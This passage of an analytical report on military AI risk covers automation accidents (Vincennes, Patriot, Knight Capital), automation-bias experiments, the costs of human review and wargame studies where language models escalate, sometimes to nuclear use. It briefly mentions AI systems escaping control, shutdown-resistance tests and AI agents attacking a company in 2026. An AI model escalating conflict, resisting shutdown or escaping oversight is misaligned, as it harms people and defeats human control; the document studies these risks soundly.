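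*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers, time pressure and scarce resources could lead the parties to field AI systems before making them safe. A long war could also weaken a state's institutions until AI systems replaced people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, which would give a badly controlled system more information and power. With machines and people from several sides acting at once, it would also be harder to notice that a system was out of control, to tell whose it was, and to intervene.

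Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. They give no numerical estimates because they think any figure would give a false impression of precision. They also say each effect might be small or even run the other way, since commanders may value predictable weapons over fast ones, AI that assists officials without replacing them could leave oversight intact, and better monitoring could make failures easier to see. All three routes also require that the parties to such wars obtain AI systems capable enough to escape control, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to forecast when that might happen.

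## Accidents with automated weapons and trading systems

Several accidents with automated weapons and trading programs have left detailed records of what the machine did, what people believed was happening, and how long they had to act. The machines followed written rules rather than using trained classifiers, so the records are better evidence of how people supervise machines under pressure than of the mistakes neural networks make.

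### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers track many aircraft at once by radar and guide missiles to the targets the crew selects. The crew, not Aegis, selected the airliner, and officers had to authorise the engagement and turn a firing key. The ship also had two automatic close-in guns, but one was out of order and the crew had set the other to hold its fire.

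The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time and gave most of his attention to the gunboats.

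The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio signal that a transponder answers with a code. The airliner replied throughout in a mode that any aircraft may use, but one operator saw a reply in a military mode that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that he had selected the airliner as it took off and then left his equipment set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

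The aircraft was climbing steadily in the final minute and 40 seconds, but the captain heard that it was descending and speeding up towards his ship. The ship's computers recorded it at 12,950 feet when the first missile left the launcher. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but relied on his colleagues' increasingly loud reports. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew, under stress and convinced that an attack was coming, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

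Several people could have stopped the engagement. One officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, noted the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. The regional commander agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data to check the ship's reports against. Several people had to authorise a missile, but this did not help either. One operator requested a guidance radar over 20 times in more than a minute, and the system rejected the requests because a colleague had not completed his part of the procedure, but nobody corrected the altitude during the delay.

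The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This weakens the case for human judgement as the safeguard, since the crew had misreported what the system correctly showed. But a fully automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and local American directives labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error had been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. If he was right, a program that applied the same criteria to perfect data might also have fired. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

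The crew's errors are also hard to separate from the design of their equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Crowe had suggested the ship's large screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that the defence secretary had promised changes to the displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the choices of procurement officials and contractors were central to how the software contributed to the accident, though it accepts that people also made mistakes.

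Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* claims that the ships' computers replaced the airliner's first track number, 4474, and then reused it for an American jet descending towards its carrier, so the crew supposedly read out the jet's data. The investigators ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships, but their timeline shows an operator on the Vincennes calling up track 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered a speed of 445 to 450 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 385. The evidence is weak and doesn't explain why so many people reported a descent, but the software may have helped to mislead them.

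### Patriot friendly fire, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, traces both accidents in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to choices the Army had made long before. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

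Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and early studies found its rules too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because operators did not have time to engage ballistic missiles manually. Hawley says that the Army was overconfident after the war. In 1992 he warned against relying on the automatic mode, but nobody acted on the warning.

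The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified.

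The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

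This crew was in the loop, since they launched the missile themselves, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had mislabelled it. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), the American military's own investigation blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence. That explanation is accurate but incomplete. Aircraft transponders fail fairly often in war, so a battery that treats a missing signal as a sign of hostility needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

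After the Tornado accident, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch, but left the computers in automatic mode. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire by itself, and the first one available did, destroying the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

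The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found Patriot's operation "largely automatic" and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more control, but judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine interceptions certainly worked and the ninth probably did.

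Hawley is less confident that adding an operator solves the problem. An Army general had asked him how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and that the Army had not trained its crews for it and had given them few points at which they could influence the computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also attributes the difference between Army practice with Patriot and Navy practice with Aegis to organisational policy. Telling all crews to trust the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes but made things worse in Kuwait.

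### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch. Tensions were already high, according to Scharre's book *Army of None*. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down an airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, and Moscow feared retaliation.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes a false missile alarm in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw "LAUNCH" on his screen, and four more warnings followed. He couldn't be certain they were wrong, but he decided not to trust the computer and reported the alarm as false. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile engines.

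Sharkey says that an autonomous system with the same inputs as Petrov would have decided to fire, but that depends on its rules. In later interviews, Petrov gave two main reasons for his doubts. A real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. A programmer could make a larger attack and radar confirmation conditions for a launch, but would have to think of them in advance, while Petrov could think of them during the alarm. This is a good reason to keep a person involved when the situation is new and there are a few minutes to spare.

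The Petrov case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The Soviet government published no inquiry at the time, so the story depends heavily on what Petrov remembered years later. His job was to report an attack, not to order a response, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Three weeks earlier, it was also people who decided to shoot down the airliner.

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both judged what they saw by what they already expected. Petrov disbelieved a false alarm because he thought a five-missile attack implausible, while the crew expected an Iranian attack and believed in one that wasn't happening. Petrov was also in a bunker, whereas the crew was in the middle of a gunfight. Human judgement may therefore be a safeguard mainly when people's expectations happen to be right, or when they have time to question them.

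### The South African gun accident, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and fired along the line of its own unit. It killed nine soldiers and wounded more than a dozen others. The soldiers in its path had no time to take cover or reach a switch.

The South African military's inquiry blamed the accident on a mechanical failure in the gun, not its fire-control computer. Early press reports had speculated about a computer fault, and writers on "killer robots" have cited the accident ever since. If the inquiry was right, no program selected the soldiers as targets, and the case is evidence about powered machinery more than about automated decisions. It still illustrates how little an off switch helps when the whole accident takes a few seconds.

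### Two trading accidents

Financial markets have much better records of how automated systems interact than armies do. These interactions don't have to be fast to go wrong. Sharkey describes two online booksellers whose programs each set a price based on the other's. In 2011, the programs raised the price of an out-of-print book from about $50 to more than $23 million within a week before anyone noticed.

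In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the two federal market regulators reported that a large investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

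High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume. The fund's program followed a rule that treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, so it sold faster even though there were few real buyers.

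An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. But the crash had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The fund's staff could have stopped its program at any time, but they had only minutes to realise that an ordinary sale was worsening a crash.

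Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. The function no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

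Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as urgent alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but not why. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function as well and increased the losses. Staff had 45 minutes to intervene, but they changed the wrong part of the system. The faulty code was an ordinary program that engineers could read, so a system does not need machine learning or great complexity to be opaque to its owners in an emergency.

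These two accidents are the clearest support for the claim that an uncorrected error continues or repeats. They also support the damage formula's point that the rate of action matters as much as the chance of error. But the systems involved acted at far higher rates than any missile battery could, so the size of these losses is not a guide to the damage weapons would cause.

### Trading halts, and why war lacks them

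American exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since the late 1980s, but prices did not fall far enough on 6 May 2010 to trigger those rules. From June 2010 regulators required a five-minute pause in trading for any larger company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace this rule with a moving band around each share's recent average price. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole market now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

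A halt gives people time to notice and understand what is happening because it delays every program's next action at once. It does not distinguish faulty prices from justified ones, and it has other drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual securities, many of them funds that hold baskets of shares, made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. Halts also work poorly against a fault like Knight's, whose orders were spread over 154 shares, many of which moved too little to trigger a pause. An SEC rule already required brokers to limit their exposure before sending orders, which was better suited to that problem. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule.

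War has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading for everyone. Every order to buy a listed share passes through a venue that can refuse it, under a regulator that all traders must obey. No such body stands between two hostile fleets, sees both sides' data, or can make both stop. A side that paused alone would leave its opponent free to fire, so each would want the other to pause first. Exchanges can also reverse some trades after an accident, whereas nobody can reverse a missile strike. After the flash crash, for example, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones.

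An army can still halt its own weapons, and the Patriot standby order was an attempt to do so. It failed because the order to end the halt also unintentionally allowed the computers to fire. A better design would have required separate decisions to ready the launchers and to fire. This would protect friendly aircraft but slow the response somewhat, and it would not stop two automated forces from provoking each other.

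### What the case records leave out

Accidents lead to inquiries, but often the only record of a successful defence is a brief log entry. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Cases like these can show how people and machines fail together, but not how often, because the study selected disasters rather than sampling all the occasions on which crews used such systems.

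The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on what the losses are divided by. Hawley counts 11 engagements, of which two hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties, two losses are about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board thought that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the rate one in a million or lower. A pilot would care most about the risk per flight. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm would want to know what share of alarms are false, but this can't be calculated from these figures because nobody has published how many false alarms the crews correctly rejected.

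Investigators also pay more attention to wrongful shots than to failures to shoot, which can be just as deadly. The Vincennes investigation listed the 1987 attack on the Stark, an American frigate, among the things on the captain's mind. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's automatic gun was on standby. Judged separately, the two incidents would have led the navy to opposite conclusions about whether its crews were too ready to fire.

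Investigators can miss a cause even when they have detailed records. The regulators' 2010 report on the flash crash did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged him with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders mattered that day is still disputed. Military records are usually less complete than trading records, and the armed forces that investigate an accident often have a stake in the result.

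Near misses would be more informative than disasters, since they are more common and include the errors that people caught. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode came close to shooting down friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. No Patriot shot one down, but the close calls reportedly came from errors in classifying and identifying aircraft, the same kind of error that led a Patriot to shoot down the Tornado 12 years later.

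## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Accident records rarely show how often people catch a machine's errors, but researchers can measure this by planting errors in the machine's output and counting how many the user misses. Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice that they could have checked. Psychologists call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

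### Missed alerts and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment from the 1990s in which American psychologists tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The simulated flight lasted just over an hour and included 100 events. The aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

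Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain these errors, since the students put it at about 82% on average, below the true 94%.

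In the experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which reported the experiment to the industry, nonetheless treated it as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid raised the share of correct responses from 82% to 94% on the 88 events it handled properly, but lowered it from about 99% to 47% on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it was wrong about more than a fifth of events. That calculation treats all events as equally important. With weapons, the acceptable error rate would be lower, since a wrongful attack is usually worse than a missed one.

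Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" supporting evidence that had not been there. Investigators who ask operators whether they checked the machine should therefore treat the answers with some caution.

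### Losing track while monitoring

If a machine fails, the person monitoring it has to take over a situation they may not have been following. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system, a program built from written rules, could do partly or entirely. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. Their understanding depended strongly on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people understood less mainly because they had stopped working things out for themselves and were only receiving information.

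Monitoring therefore makes people slower to notice and understand a fault, and both delays affect whether an override arrives in time. Giving the operator more of the work helps with only part of the problem. In later experiments that compared aids with different degrees of automation, people had trouble returning to manual control only after using the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all of them. Automation also does not necessarily free attention for other tasks. Skitka's students who had the aid found the work as hard as those without it, and were no better at keeping the symbol on its target.

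### Missile retargeting and aircraft identification

The engineer Mary Cummings studied automation bias while working on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect to a new target in flight. A test of prototype retargeting software suggested that controllers might defer to it too readily, and more automation did not necessarily improve their performance. The test was a trial of an interface design, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. In a separate simulation of Tomahawk planning, people used the software significantly more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

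*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds to decide from visible features whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

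People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. In their view, people who know the least about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know it well can tell when to check.

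The evidence for the two ends of this curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there were few real experts. Changing an answer can also be a good decision, because some of the advice was right. Most participants were bad at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

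Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and the civilians after 23%. (The text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, a similar ratio.) The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Descriptions of testing had almost no effect on the civilians.

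Someone who never changes an answer rejects the machine's good advice along with its bad advice, so a low rate of switching is not good in itself. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked separately at the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves, and counted how often participants followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. They conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

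Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right during practice, against 52% for the civilians, and the original survey had found that people who did well during practice were less likely to change their answers. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, before AI chatbots became common. The cadets' attention to testing did not help them here, because an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Considering testing was sensible given the information they had, but it would leave them exposed to errors if a well-tested system met conditions that its testers had not tried.

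### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with higher imagined stakes. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer half the time.

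| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Most first answers were right, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong when it disagreed. People deferred to it anyway, more often if they thought it was intelligent. Its appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people still reversed 65.1% of their answers in response to a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

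These numbers measure something slightly different from automation bias. The symbol had gone by the time the robot gave its opinion, so participants had no evidence left to check. They had only a memory that they doubted, and their average confidence was about 55 out of 100. There was also no human adviser for comparison. People who are unsure may defer to almost any confident second opinion, and participants in the aircraft experiments followed human analysts nearly as often as AI. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that the people on the ground were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that bad advice to attack may meet more resistance than bad advice to hold fire.

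### Checking the work of recent AI systems

Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how well people check AI output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 46 of which it had answered correctly and 76 incorrectly. When people saw the model's top answers, their accuracy rose well above its usual level on the questions the model had got right, but did not meaningfully improve on those it had got wrong. They adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An organisation would most want a person's judgement on the questions the model gets wrong, so the result is a problem for any scheme that refers the machine's doubtful cases to people and shows them its answer.

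*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A court can give a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, but a reviewer must first check that the claim meets a list of requirements. Reviewers working alone were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. When they used the assistant, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more by following its correct recommendations than they lost by following incorrect ones. For most requirements, reviewer and assistant together did better than the assistant alone.

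Much of the difference probably comes from the task. A reviewer with a legal file can look up whether a requirement has been met and can check the file again later. Some targeting is similar, such as choosing a building to strike next week from photographs that an analyst can re-examine. A decision about an approaching aircraft is closer to Holbrook's experiment, because the evidence is fleeting and there is little time to decide.

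### Volunteers and trained crews

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, who had little to lose by being wrong, and there is good evidence that this matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for automation bias, nine of which found it. Five of those nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

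This gives reason to doubt that a trained crew would follow random advice two-thirds of the time, but it doesn't show that training removes the problem. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong suggestion, though novices are more likely to follow it. More experienced pilots have sometimes made more omission errors. Training can also make the problem worse if it teaches people to trust the system, as it did with the Patriot crews in 2003.

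Laboratory experiments may overstate how well people catch a machine's errors. Participants work in quiet, know they are being tested, and see a faulty recommendation every few minutes, whereas a military crew might go months without one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Volunteers may be more careless than soldiers but also more alert to errors, and these experiments cannot establish which effect is larger in combat.

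### Too little trust

Some soldiers say they distrust machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants received advice on an ethical dilemma from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following it blindly. However, these answers show what people think of a machine, which can be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. Skitka's students underrated their computer aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Moral advice is also easier to dismiss than a claim about what a radar has detected, because people feel entitled to their own view of right and wrong.

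Distrusting a machine when it is right can be as dangerous as trusting it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, stating that its Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew's mistake about the altitude was more a failure to consult the machine than a refusal to believe it.

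Because both errors occur, a general instruction to trust machines more, or less, will reduce one and increase the other. Operators need to know the circumstances in which a particular system fails, which is more specific than the knowledge of AI that the surveys measured.

### Remedies

Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked in crews of one or two with the same simulator and an equally unreliable aid. Some received the usual instructions, some were ordered to verify all of the aid's instructions, and some received both this order and an explanation of automation bias and how to avoid it. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside each of the aid's instructions.

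The explanation helped, but the orders, the prompt and the second person made no significant difference. Students who had received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training and 3.31 after an order to verify. That is a third fewer than after normal training, but still more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Nothing reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid was silent, perhaps because there was no message to remind them to check.

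The second person's failure does not show that independent review is useless. The two students watched the same screen and saw the same wrong instructions, and the co-pilot also had a stack of multiplication problems to do. A proper test would leave a second reviewer free to concentrate, provide separate evidence, and hide the first reviewer's answer. None of the experiments described here did this.

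Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful people feel accountable. CSET emphasises the equipment instead, because interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. It recommends keeping interfaces consistent when engineers upgrade a system.

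Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations meant to make a machine's reasoning less opaque can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, particularly among people who know little about AI. They cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make users check the output independently.

Forced delay is one such design. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving them advice only if they request it. They cite an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance this way, but the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants in Holbrook's own experiments could take as long as they wanted and had to commit to an answer before hearing from the robot, yet most still deferred to it. Delay is likely to help only if people have something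 to examine in that time.

A more promising approach is to hide the machine's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the researchers also divided questions into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the model's own answers. This did not produce the same pattern of overreliance. In targeting, one analyst might identify the kind of vehicle in a photograph and another might check whether people are nearby, with neither told that the software had nominated the vehicle for attack. This would take more staff and time.

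### When review is worth its delay

Whether human review is worthwhile depends partly on how many errors it catches and how many correct decisions it overturns. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors stops 30 wrongful attacks and lets 70 through. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 correct targets, the military loses 45 of them. The share of wrong targets among those approved falls from 10% to 7.6%.

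The reviewer loses 1.5 correct targets for each error caught, while discarding targets at random would lose nine. Ignoring delay, review is worthwhile if preventing one wrongful attack matters more than losing 1.5 correct targets, and most people would accept that exchange if the wrong target were a family home. The table shows how the result varies with the quality of the review and of the software.

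| Invented case | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct targets lost | Correct targets lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, as above | 30 | 70 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject | 51 | 49 | 88 | 1.7 |
| One reviewer with better evidence, who catches 80% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.56 |
| One reviewer who sees only the 200 most doubtful targets, which include 80 of the errors | 24 | 76 | 6 | 0.25 |
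| One reviewer, but software that makes only 10 errors | 3 | 7 | 50 | 17 |

Delay adds to the losses. At two minutes per target, one reviewer needs more than 33 hours to get through the list. If 60 of the correct targets that the reviewer approves escape in that time, the total loss is 105, or 3.5 for each error caught. Better evidence that raised the catch rate to 80% would reduce the loss per error caught to 1.3, if it took no longer to examine. With a faster review, fewer targets would escape, but the catch rate would fall if the reviewer saved time by skipping the evidence.

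The harm from rejecting a correct target varies even more than these figures do. Rejecting a bridge by mistake does little harm because the software can nominate it again the next day, but rejecting a missile on its way to a ship may lead to the deaths of the crew. The case for review is therefore strongest for planned attacks on fixed targets and weakest for last-ditch defence.

The table shows that reviewing only doubtful targets is efficient if the software's confidence is a good guide to its errors and people do as well on hard cases as on easy ones. The 2026 experiment with low-confidence questions gives reason to doubt the second assumption, at least if reviewers can see the software's answer. The last row shows a different problem, which is that better software leaves fewer errors to catch, while a reviewer who rejects 5% of correct targets still loses about as many as before. If reviewers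 also become less watchful because the software is usually right, and catch only 10% of its errors, they will stop one wrongful attack and lose 50 correct targets.

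## Tests and incidents with AI models given power to act

Armed forces are trying out programs that could take several steps by themselves, whereas software that nominates a target leaves the next step to a person. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text. The same model can summarise a report, draft a war plan or, if its operators connect it to other software, carry the plan out. Researchers have studied what such models decide mostly by having them play national leaders in invented crises. They have also tested whether models let people shut them down. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company during a test that went wrong.

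### The first simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put a language model in charge of eight invented countries at once. Each country had a short history and a set of goals, some of which conflicted. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation. They ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

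All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, and each simulation contained hundreds of actions. From the neutral start, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation, although a few violent runs could account for most of them. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear action, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear.

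No people played this game, but Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. They suggest that the models may have learned from academic writing on international relations, which deals more with how countries escalate than with how they stop, but they did not test this. They also warn that their prompts probably affected the results.

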